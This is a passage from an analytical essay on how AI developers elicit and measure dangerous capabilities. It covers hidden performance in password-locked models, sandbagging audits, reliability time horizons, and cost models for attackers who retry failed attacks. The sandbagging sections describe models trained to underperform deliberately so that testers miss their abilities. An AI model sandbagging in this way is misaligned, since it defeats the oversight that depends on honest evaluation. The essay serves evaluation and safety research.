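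Fine-tuning worked very well with good examples. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When there were no examples, rewarding the model for its better answers still recovered most of its coding ability. This worked less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating such a weak model that it gave few correct solutions to reward.

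Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned password-locked models on answers from a mediocre model, and the models often performed far worse than they did with the password. They noted that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. Testers are thus most likely to miss an ability when no available person or model can match it.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, introduced a second kind of test model, called "circuit-broken", which is trained so that its internal processing is disrupted when the password is missing. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tried several recovery methods on both kinds in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). On one password-locked model, five solved examples in the prompt brought accuracy to 51%, while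 full fine-tuning brought it to only 18%. On the circuit-broken version, the same methods reached 28% and 29%. A new method, which retrains only the parts of the network whose connections weaken most when the model underperforms, reached 52% on the password-locked model and 39% on the circuit-broken one. Testers who used only one standard method could have missed much of one model's ability.

Refusals hide abilities too, because a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that can't. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's models refused, or gave only a safe partial answer to, between 0.1% and 30% of the questions in one test of practical biological knowledge. OpenAI counts these responses as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose a model gets 55% of the questions right and 15% wrong, and refuses the other 30%. Its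 raw score is 55%, and OpenAI's rule raises it to 85%. If the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest, its true score is 79%. The rule prevents refusals from hiding a model's ability, though it can overstate that ability.

Sandbagging is harder to deal with because the model appears to be trying. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models. Two underperformed unless they received a password, and the other three didn't sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly and mistook all three normal models for sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly.

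Retraining on a single correct example fully restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models, though for one of them the researchers established this only after the game. It also raised the score of a model that was not sandbagging by 10 points on difficult science questions, which misled the team. That confusion matters much less for a threshold, because a developer deciding on safeguards needs to know how well the model can do, regardless of why it did badly at first. An attacker able to retrain a model that was not sandbagging could get the same 10 points.

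This remedy has two weaknesses. One sandbagger hid its ability only on hacking challenges, and retraining it on other tasks revealed almost none of that ability, so testers need correct examples of the dangerous task itself. Taylor and colleagues also warn that planted sandbagging may be easier to remove than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals or reasoning.

### What each kind of error costs

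The worse it is to miss a threshold crossing than to raise a false alarm, the less likely a crossing has to be to justify safeguards. Let q be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold, L the loss from missing a crossing and A the loss from a false alarm. Safeguards are worth having when qL is greater than (1 − q)A, or equivalently when q is greater than A/(A + L). The developer should therefore act at a probability of 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but wait for 20% if it is only four times as bad.

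False alarms cause problems. A model that refuses to help attackers find flaws in software will often refuse defenders as well. OpenAI faced this problem in February 2026. It applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, while trying to keep the same abilities available to defenders. Also, if a company declares model after model dangerous and no harm follows, its staff and regulators may take the next warning less seriously.

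The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Extra monitoring disrupts less than restricting access, which disrupts less than halting development, so one piece of weak evidence can justify extra monitoring but not a halt. The harm from a miss also varies. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add safeguards later, but a company that has published the weights cannot recall them. Davidson and colleagues accept that developers who monitor use and can cut it off may need a smaller buffer.

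### Whose effort the tests should match

Developers can do things with a model that few attackers can, such as removing its refusals, training it on examples from a stronger model, and telling it when it has found the right answer. In the AISI experiments on Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 8.3 points when it didn't. Even the lower figure comes from generous scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone who asks a model how to grow a virus may not find out for weeks.

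Some of the most effective ways to elicit a model's best performance take hardly any skill. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by up to 59%, and an attacker needs only money to buy the extra tokens. If the model's weights were stolen or published, outsiders would also gain many of the developer's advantages.

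OpenAI aims to match the adversary in its threat model, which can address both points if testers specify the attacker's budget and access. METR (2026) describes a model's ability as a curve, s(x), the score the model reaches when x is spent. If the attacker can spend B, the relevant result is s(B), measured with the tools and information that attacker would have. A novice with a chat subscription and a state agency with stolen weights differ in both budget and access, so their results come from different points on different curves.

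The cost of human labour can help to set B. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, the blogger joelbkr notes that on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skills, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that would cost hundreds of dollars in human labour. An attacker who would otherwise hire a hacker has reason to spend up to the hacker's fee, so a test that ends after a few dollars of spending ends too early.

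The same curve can help developers decide how large a margin to leave. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised success on hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the price of tokens falls to a quarter during the model's life, an attacker with the same money gets two more doublings, worth about 11 points. A developer worried about a 30% success rate would therefore act at about 19%. This calculation holds only while the curve keeps rising at that pace, and it leaves out better methods, which would need their own margin.

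### Lucky successes and flawed tasks

A single success can mislead testers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives the right answer a quarter of the time. Some tasks also have faults that let a model succeed without the ability being tested. When METR (2026) revised its test tasks in January 2026, it changed or removed some that had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes. Taylor and colleagues saw several models reach almost perfect scores at tic-tac-toe after training on one game. The computer opponent always played the same way, so the models could repeat the winning moves.

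Searching for the best setup makes the problem worse. Suppose testers try 20 setups, run each ten times, and each has a true success rate of 50%. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 79% on average, purely by chance. The assumption of Bova and colleagues fails here because the best score is higher than the true success rate. Testers can correct this by choosing the best setup from one batch of attempts, then measuring it again on a new batch.

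To guard against luck, McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts. That is sensible for comparing models, but it misses a good deal of real ability. A model that succeeds 10% of the time meets this standard in only about 8% of five-attempt tests, and a model needs a success rate of about 31% to have an even chance. When a model succeeds only once at a dangerous task, testers would do better to read the record of that attempt. If the model found a real flaw and exploited it, the success shows that the ability exists, however many attempts it took. A success that relied on a loophole in the test doesn't show this, even if the model repeats it.

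### When testers can stop

There is always another prompt or tool to try, so the best result found depends on when testers stop. They can raise the token budget until the score levels off. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as level when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that standard, none of the ten models they examined on hacking challenges had levelled off at 50 million tokens, so testers following this rule would have had to continue.

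Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposed using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when attempts are too short to succeed, falls as the token budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Testers have a reason to stop lengthening attempts when the cost per success is lowest, because an attacker gets the most successes for the money at that point.

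*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points to a similar limit. Four agent systems kept improving as their budgets grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gains shrank until one long attempt no longer improved faster than a set of separate attempts. Past that point, testers can learn as much from more attempts as from longer ones. AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough. But a precise estimate applies only to the setup being tested. No stopping rule can account for methods that don't exist yet, which is why METR retests every six months.

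### New tasks and higher success rates

Better elicitation can let a model solve tasks it could not solve before, and it can make the model succeed more often on tasks it already solved sometimes. People often confuse these two effects, and AISI's results contain both. About 8% of its hacking tasks stayed unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The time horizon at 80% success also grew, which shows that models had become dependable on longer tasks.

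The two effects can look identical in an average. Take a model that succeeds 20% of the time on five tasks and never on another five, which averages 10%. One improvement raises the five impossible tasks to 20%. Another leaves them impossible and raises the first five to 40%. Either way the average becomes 20%, but the results for an attacker are very different:

| | New tasks | Higher success rate |
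|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 100 attempts | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Chance that three attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks | 0.8% | 3.2% |

A threshold based on the best of many attempts would reflect only the new tasks, while one based on reliability would mainly reflect the higher success rate.

Most of the evidence for the elicitation gap consists of average scores that rose when testers found a better setup. This evidence supports testing with the best setup, but a developer can accept it and still require a minimum success rate, as Anthropic did in 2023. Treating a single success as enough requires a further reason, such as evidence that rare successes soon become common or that failed attempts barely set an attacker back.

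## How soon occasional success becomes consistent success

A developer also has reason to act on a single success if it is an early warning. If the next model will routinely do what the current one does once in twenty attempts, a developer that waits for reliable success will have little time to prepare safeguards. The time available depends on how fast success rates rise from one model to the next, and METR has kept the most useful record of that increase.

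### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is usually the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a few seconds. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is to write code that makes a financial program run 30 times faster.

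METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. Testers run a model six times on each task, look for successes that came from gaming the scoring, and fit a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

odds of success = (h / t)ᵇ

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and t is the length of the task. The model's 50% horizon is h, so the odds are even when t equals h. The parameter b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

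The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models of 2025 and for the most recent ones with figures at both success rates.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 10 min | 6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 8 |
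| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 |

In the 14 months from the first model to the last, the 50% horizon grew at least 16-fold and the 80% horizon almost 19-fold. On these tasks, the length that models can complete fairly dependably has therefore grown about as fast as the length they can complete occasionally, though it started lower.

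### The lag between 50% and 80%

If both horizons double in the same time, D, and the 50% horizon is r times as long as the 80% horizon, then the 80% horizon reaches any given length later by

lag = D × log₂(r)

Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months and a ratio of about five, which gives a lag of 16 months. Progress has since sped up, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). At that rate, the lag is a little over eight months for a ratio of five and twelve months for a ratio of ten.

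METR's past estimates provide a check on the formula, because they show when a model first reached each length at each success rate.

| Task length | First model at 50% | First model at 80% | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | GPT-4, March 2023 | o1, December 2024 | 21 months |
| 20 minutes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version), October 2024 | o3, April 2025 | 6 months |
| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 months |
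| 2 hours | o3, April 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 12 months |
| 3 hours | GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 8 months |

These lags are approximate because METR doesn't test every model and companies release models at irregular intervals. Still, for tasks of 20 minutes or more, leading models went from 50% to 80% success within a year.

### A constant chance of failure

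An early warning usually starts from a success rate well below 50%, and some uses need one well above 80%. To extend the calculation in both directions, one needs an assumption about how success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

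p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as h amounts to two such tasks in a row, and the model gets through both a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Under this model, each doubling of the horizon replaces the success rate on a given task with its square root. A success rate of 1% becomes 10%, then 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. These five doublings take 18 months at the current pace, after which AI models would usually complete a task that they almost always fail today. Reaching 99% would take another 14 months, because each doubling only halves the failure rate when success rates are already high.

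| Change in success rate | Doublings | Lag if horizons double every 3.6 months | Lag if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 50% | 2.1 | 8 months | 15 months |
| 5% to 80% | 3.7 | 13 months | 26 months |
| 50% to 80% | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 50% to 98% | 5.1 | 18 months | 36 months |
| 50% to 99% | 6.1 | 22 months | 43 months |

Ord found that a model with a constant failure rate fitted the data from Kwa and colleagues fairly well, but it underestimates how often AI models fail short tasks. It predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, and the ratio is larger for every AI model in the first table.

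Tasks that take a person the same time are not equally hard for a model. METR examined the results of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under Ord's model, its success rate on each of these tasks would have been between 40% and 63%, and six runs would have given the same result every time on fewer than one task in ten, compared with the roughly two in three that METR found.

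A model's average success rate on two-hour tasks can rise from 50% to 80% because the model becomes more reliable on tasks it sometimes solves, or because it starts solving tasks it always failed before. The difference matters for early warning. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which suggests that the first effect is large. But the lag between 50% and 80% describes a group of tasks, and a model could take much less or much more time to become reliable at a particular dangerous task.

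Estimates for 99% are even weaker, because they depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve. Ord's model puts 99% reliability 22 months after 50%. METR's type of curve gives 28 months if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and 40 months if it is a tenth. Nobody has measured which is right. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

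### How far to trust the lag

Horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, which is wide because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The tenfold ratio for that model could therefore be mostly noise. The 80% figure is also not an independent measurement. METR points out that its curve has only two parameters, so a model that improves on very long tasks can get a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon without getting worse at short ones.

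Errors in the human times affect the lag less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertainty about those times included. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount also leaves the ratio between the two horizons unchanged, so it does not affect the lag. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people took on the harder tasks, a bias that would matter.

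Equal proportional gains in time horizon may not take equal amounts of time, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In the new fit, 30-minute tasks were about as hard for models as 2-minute tasks. So a model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both gains are tenfold.

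Fithian's finding may explain the shortest lag in METR's record. The best 80% horizon rose from 6 minutes to 24 in the four months between o1 and o3, then took ten months to triple. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the same data, links the quick rise to the arrival of reinforcement learning and reports that the 80% trend returned to its earlier slope after o3. If Fithian is right, part of the jump happened because the 80% horizon was crossing a range where longer tasks are barely harder. Either way, for tasks that take people several hours, a lag of 8 to 12 months looks like a better guide than 6 months.

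### How training turns rare successes into common ones

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but if it solves a problem 1% of the time, 64 attempts give it a 47% chance of at least one success to learn from.

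This training therefore converts a high pass@k into a high pass@1, the success rate on a first attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts the original models caught up and often solved more problems. They concluded that the training mostly raised the probability of solutions the model could already find, and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

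Two replies dispute the second half of that conclusion. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, reported that training a small model for much longer and on more varied problems let it solve some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Wen and colleagues (2025) argued that original models often reach the correct final answer through faulty reasoning, which inflates their scores when they have hundreds of tries. When the researchers also required correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead.

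Neither reply disputes the gain in first-attempt success, which is the finding an early warning relies on. If Yue and colleagues are right, the best results from many attempts today are a good forecast of what training will soon make models do reliably. If their critics are right, the forecast is incomplete, because the next model will also do things that today's model never does. The mechanism is strongest where a program can check success quickly, as in coding. It gives much less reason to expect fast gains where checking success requires weeks of laboratory work.

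OpenAI's reverse-engineering results fit this pattern, since GPT-6 Astra solved more of the tasks on its first attempt than GPT-5.6 Sol had within four.

### Slower progress outside benchmarks

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that dependable performance on real work is far behind benchmark performance. Naam took figures on work inside OpenAI and Google from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a Google model card, and compared them with the horizons predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, he put the internal horizon at roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The predicted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

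A 33-fold gap amounts to five doublings, which would take 18 months at the current pace. It would take longer if Naam is right that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

The comparison has weaknesses. Naam's benchmark horizons are extrapolations from an index of general ability, not METR's measurements. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as specified, which lower an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model needs to succeed on 94% of the others to average 80%, but only on 59% to average 50%. Kwa and colleagues earlier found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace. However, their data ended in early 2025 and could have revealed only large differences. The gap itself is therefore well supported, but the evidence that it is widening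 covers only a few months.

### Flat reliability scores

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton seem to contradict the idea that consistent success quickly follows occasional success. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of agent tasks, with five runs per task. At every leading company, accuracy rose substantially, but the researchers' overall reliability score improved only a little.

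The consistency score is a poor test of the early-warning argument, because the group designed it to be separate from accuracy. If a model's success rate on every task rises from 20% to 80%, its score doesn't change. If the rate rises from 10% to 50%, the score falls from 0.64 to zero, although the model is now five times as likely to succeed. Using only five runs also narrows the score's range, because a model that succeeds half the time will average 0.2 by chance instead of zero.

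Getting the same result every time also counts for only one ninth of the overall score, because consistency of results makes up a third of the wider consistency score, which makes up a third of the overall score. Taking similar actions each time counts too, though an attacker would hardly care if each successful run took different actions.

The robustness score has a similar weakness because it is a ratio of two accuracies. If a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 80% under normal conditions and from 32% to 64% when tools fail, its robustness score stays at 0.8, even though its accuracy when tools fail has doubled.

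The Princeton results do count against the stronger claim that better models become steady and predictable in every respect. Someone who relies on a model's stated confidence to tell good work from bad would have gained much less from two years of progress than accuracy scores suggest. This limits users who have no outside way to check the work.

A large gap between pass@3 and pass^3 shows that a model is inconsistent now, but it doesn't show how long the model will stay that way. If a model's success rates across tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would solve 75% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 25% all three times, a threefold drop. The gap tends to be smaller for stronger models. In the software-repair tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the drop over five attempts was 3.4-fold for DeepSWE-preview and 1.6-fold for the stronger Devstral-2.

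### Human experts fail too

Models would need years of further progress to reach a 99% success rate on long tasks, but 99% may be the wrong standard. Kwa and colleagues recorded 558 attempts at their longer tasks by skilled people, mostly professionals with about five years of relevant experience, and only 286 (51%) succeeded.

That figure understates what experts can do. METR notes that people often failed for reasons unrelated to task difficulty, so it left failed attempts out of its estimates of task length. When ErnestScribbler included them as evidence that the tasks were longer than estimated, model horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Longer tasks may also reduce people's success rates less than models'. Ord observed that human success on METR's tasks seemed to fall more slowly with length than a constant failure rate would predict.

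Human specialists normally succeed at most difficult jobs and fail at some, and a model does not have to do better than that to replace one. Very high reliability standards come from fields where a single failure kills people. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Most attackers don't need that level of reliability because they can accept some failures.

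Some tasks need near-perfect success. METR cautions that where errors have serious consequences and are hard to detect, automation may be worthwhile only at a success rate of 98% or more. For a harm that depends on such tasks, AI would reach the dangerous level about 18 months after 50% success under Ord's model, and later under METR's type of curve.

### How early a developer should act

A developer can use the lag to work out the success rate at which to start preparing. Suppose it fears a model that completes a dangerous task half the time, and its safeguards will take seven months to build, or about two doublings. Under Ord's model, squaring a success rate gives the rate one doubling earlier, so a model that will reach 50% in two doublings succeeds about 6% of the time now. The developer should start building the safeguards at that point. If they took eleven months, or about three doublings,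 it would have to start at 0.4%, which few tests could distinguish from zero.

Evaluators sometimes see no period of occasional success. On AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Small tests of successive models can easily miss a stage that lasts only a few months, so a developer that relies on early warning has to test models during training as well as before release.

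A warning about the next model is also a weaker reason to restrict the current one. A model that succeeds 6% of the time does not improve when its successor reaches 50%, and the developer can test the successor separately. Rare success is a reason to start building safeguards, but it is a reason to apply them now only if someone could soon raise the current model's success rate. That is a serious possibility once a developer has published the weights, because anyone who can check whether an attempt succeeded could then use reinforcement learning to make success common.

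## When failed attempts cost an attacker little

A single success in testing can also justify safeguards if failures barely set an attacker back. Someone who can easily try again, and who can tell when an attempt has worked, has little need for a reliable model. How far this holds depends on the resources an attempt takes, whether a failure gets the attacker caught, whether the attacker can tell success from failure, and whether the attacker can undo a failed step and retry it.

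To see the effect of each feature, suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts at an attack, and each attempt costs $50.

### Unlimited retries and a perfect check

In the simplest case, a failure costs the attacker $50 and nothing else, and a perfect verifier shows at once whether an attempt has worked. The attacker keeps going until one does. If c is the cost of an attempt, then

expected cost per success = c / p

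If each attempt costs $50 and has a 2% chance of success, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average, which cost $2,500. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of succeeding at least once needs 149 attempts, which cost $7,450. At a success rate of 50%, these costs fall to $100 and $250.

When failed attempts cost an attacker little, a model's reliability only changes how much the attacker spends per success. At $50 per attempt, raising the success rate from 2% to 50% lowers the average cost of a success from $2,500 to $100. Cutting the cost of an attempt to $2 while the success rate stays at 2% would have the same effect. An attacker who expects to steal a million dollars would go ahead in any of these cases.

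*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to compare language models with each other and with human experts. The comparison suggests that a threshold could be set where c/p falls below the fee of a specialist who could do the same job. If the specialist charges $10,000, a success rate of 0.5% is enough. Such a threshold would cover more models every year. On difficult mathematics problems, Erol and colleagues found that the lowest cost of a correct answer roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

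The cost per success has to include the failed attempts. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a search for software flaws in which the run that found the worst flaw cost under $50. The whole search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. They warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Their search came close to the simple case, because a standard tool detects memory errors and had not yet given a false alarm.

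Checking costs money too. If an expert must spend $1,000 worth of time checking each attempt, the cost per success at a 2% success rate rises from $2,500 to $52,500. At a 50% success rate, it is only $2,100. Reliability still affects the cost of an attack, but that cost may now decide whether the attack is worth trying. Checking can also take longer than the attempts themselves. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and progress then depended on how fast people could verify, report and fix them.

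### Failures that get the attacker caught

Now suppose defenders catch each failure with probability d, and catching one ends the campaign. An attempt can succeed, with probability p. It can fail and get the attacker caught, with probability (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Only the first two outcomes end the campaign, so the chance that it ends in success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

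With a 2% success rate and a 10% chance of getting caught on each attempt, the attacker has a 17% chance of succeeding before being caught. A bigger budget hardly helps, because the campaign lasts only eight or nine attempts on average and costs about $420. Raising the success rate to 50%, which saved the attacker $2,400 in the simple case, here raises the chance of succeeding to 91%.

| Chance that defenders catch a failure | 2% success rate | 10% success rate | 50% success rate |
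|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% | 17% | 53% | 91% |
| 50% | 4% | 18% | 67% |
| 100% | 2% | 10% | 50% |

If defenders never catch a failure, a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, and the risk follows pass@k. If they catch every failure, the attacker gets one try, and the risk equals pass@1. A model's unreliability protects people only when defenders catch failures fairly often. When they catch one failure in a hundred, an attacker using even the 2% model succeeds two times out of three.

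Defenders who notice an attacker must also remove it. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested AI attackers in simulated networks, with and without AI defenders. The attackers reached 41% to 100% of their objectives in undefended networks and 0% to 55% in defended ones. Some of this drop came from defenders securing machines in advance, which lowers p without involving detection. In one simulated company, a small defending model spotted the intruder ten times as fast as a larger model did. But it locked itself out and failed to replace compromised passwords, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. So d has to be the chance that defenders notice a failed attempt and then remove the attacker.

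Some attackers can simply move on to another victim. With the 2% model and a 10% chance of getting caught, an attacker would go through about six targets per success, and the cost per success would still be $2,500. Detection raises the price only if getting caught costs the attacker something, such as an account, a tool or their freedom. If that loss is worth L, the cost per success becomes

(c + (1 − p)dL) / p

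For a loss of $10,000, this is $51,500 at a 2% success rate and $1,100 at 50%.

Governments stockpile ways to exploit unknown software flaws, and using one today may make it useless later. Axelrod and Iliev studied this loss in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). They call an exploit's ability to stay undiscovered after use its "stealth", as The University Record explains in *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*. An attacker whose only exploit has little stealth needs a model that uses it correctly the first time.

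### Failures that look like successes

Research on picking the best of many attempts mostly assumes an accurate verifier, which rarely exists, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. Suppose that a fraction f of failures pass the attacker's check, that every real success passes too, and that the attacker uses the first result that passes. The chance that this result is real has the same form as before:

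p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If the check passes 10% of failures, only 17% of the results it accepts from the model with a 2% success rate are real successes. More attempts do not raise that share. An attacker who makes 149 attempts will collect about three real successes and fifteen false ones, with no way to tell them apart.

An unreliable model therefore needs a much better check. For nine in ten accepted results to be real successes, the check can pass at most 0.23% of failures if the model succeeds 2% of the time, but 11% if it succeeds 50% of the time. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares artificial checks built to reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, only about one in thirteen results accepted by even the strictest check would be real successes.

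*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), also known as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, tested the effect on short programming problems. Each problem had a standard set of unit tests, which served as the check, and a much larger hidden set, which showed whether a program really worked. The researchers collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on one benchmark and 50 on another. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Some could not match a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts, because their programs that passed the check were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt.

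Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the check lost points, and finding no passing program scored zero. When the penalty was four points, the best policy for all four models was to stop after five attempts or fewer, even though extra attempts carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty, the best policy was to make no attempts.

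On a single problem, the share of accepted programs that are correct stays the same however many attempts the attacker makes. Across many problems, the share falls with each attempt, because most of the easy problems are finished early and accepted programs are more often wrong on the hard ones that remain. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with rough figures for a small Llama model. On any attempt, the model has an 87% chance of solving each of the easier 58% of problems and a 13% chance of solving each of the rest, and the standard tests accept a quarter of its wrong programs. A program accepted on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. The share eventually settles at 37%.

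The exercises were short, the models were older, and the effect came largely from problems with poor tests. For some models, false successes built up slowly, so further attempts stayed worthwhile for longer. The penalty also depends on whether the attacker can try faulty exploits on a real target without consequences, which provides a second, better check. If defenders are watching, each faulty exploit the attacker uses is another failure they might detect.

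Later work has tested repeated sampling without a reliable way to check answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but it was the most common answer for only 45%. Accuracy from picking the most common answer stopped improving after about 64 attempts. When the model's most common answer is wrong, extra attempts make that answer more likely to be picked. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* found that using a model to score partial solutions helped when there were few samples. With many samples, it did worse than plain repeated sampling because the scoring model ranked candidates wrongly.

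But attackers can also improve the check. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, had a model generate many answers and check them itself, and results kept improving as they scaled this up. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) got better checks from finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria. In the running example, three checks that each pass 10% of failures, and whose mistakes are independent, would together pass only 0.1%. The share of accepted results that are real successes would then rise from 17% to 95%. If all three checks had the same blind spot, the extra two would add nothing. The ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues found therefore applies to any given check, but a developer should not assume that an attacker will have only a bad one.

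### Attempts that fail together

The calculations so far use the same 2% chance of success for every attempt. If 2% is an average over many targets, retrying may help an attacker much less. In the extreme case, the model succeeds on every attempt against 2% of targets and never against the others. An attacker who makes 149 attempts at one randomly chosen target then has a 2% chance of breaking in, instead of 95%.

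Bay and Yearick measured the correlation between the outcomes of a model's attempts at the same problem. The correlation is 0 if every problem is equally hard for the model and 1 if the model solves each problem either always or never. It was between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama models on two sets of mathematics problems. In a separate comparison of five sessions on the same problems, each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, so attempts fail together mainly because some problems are harder for the model.

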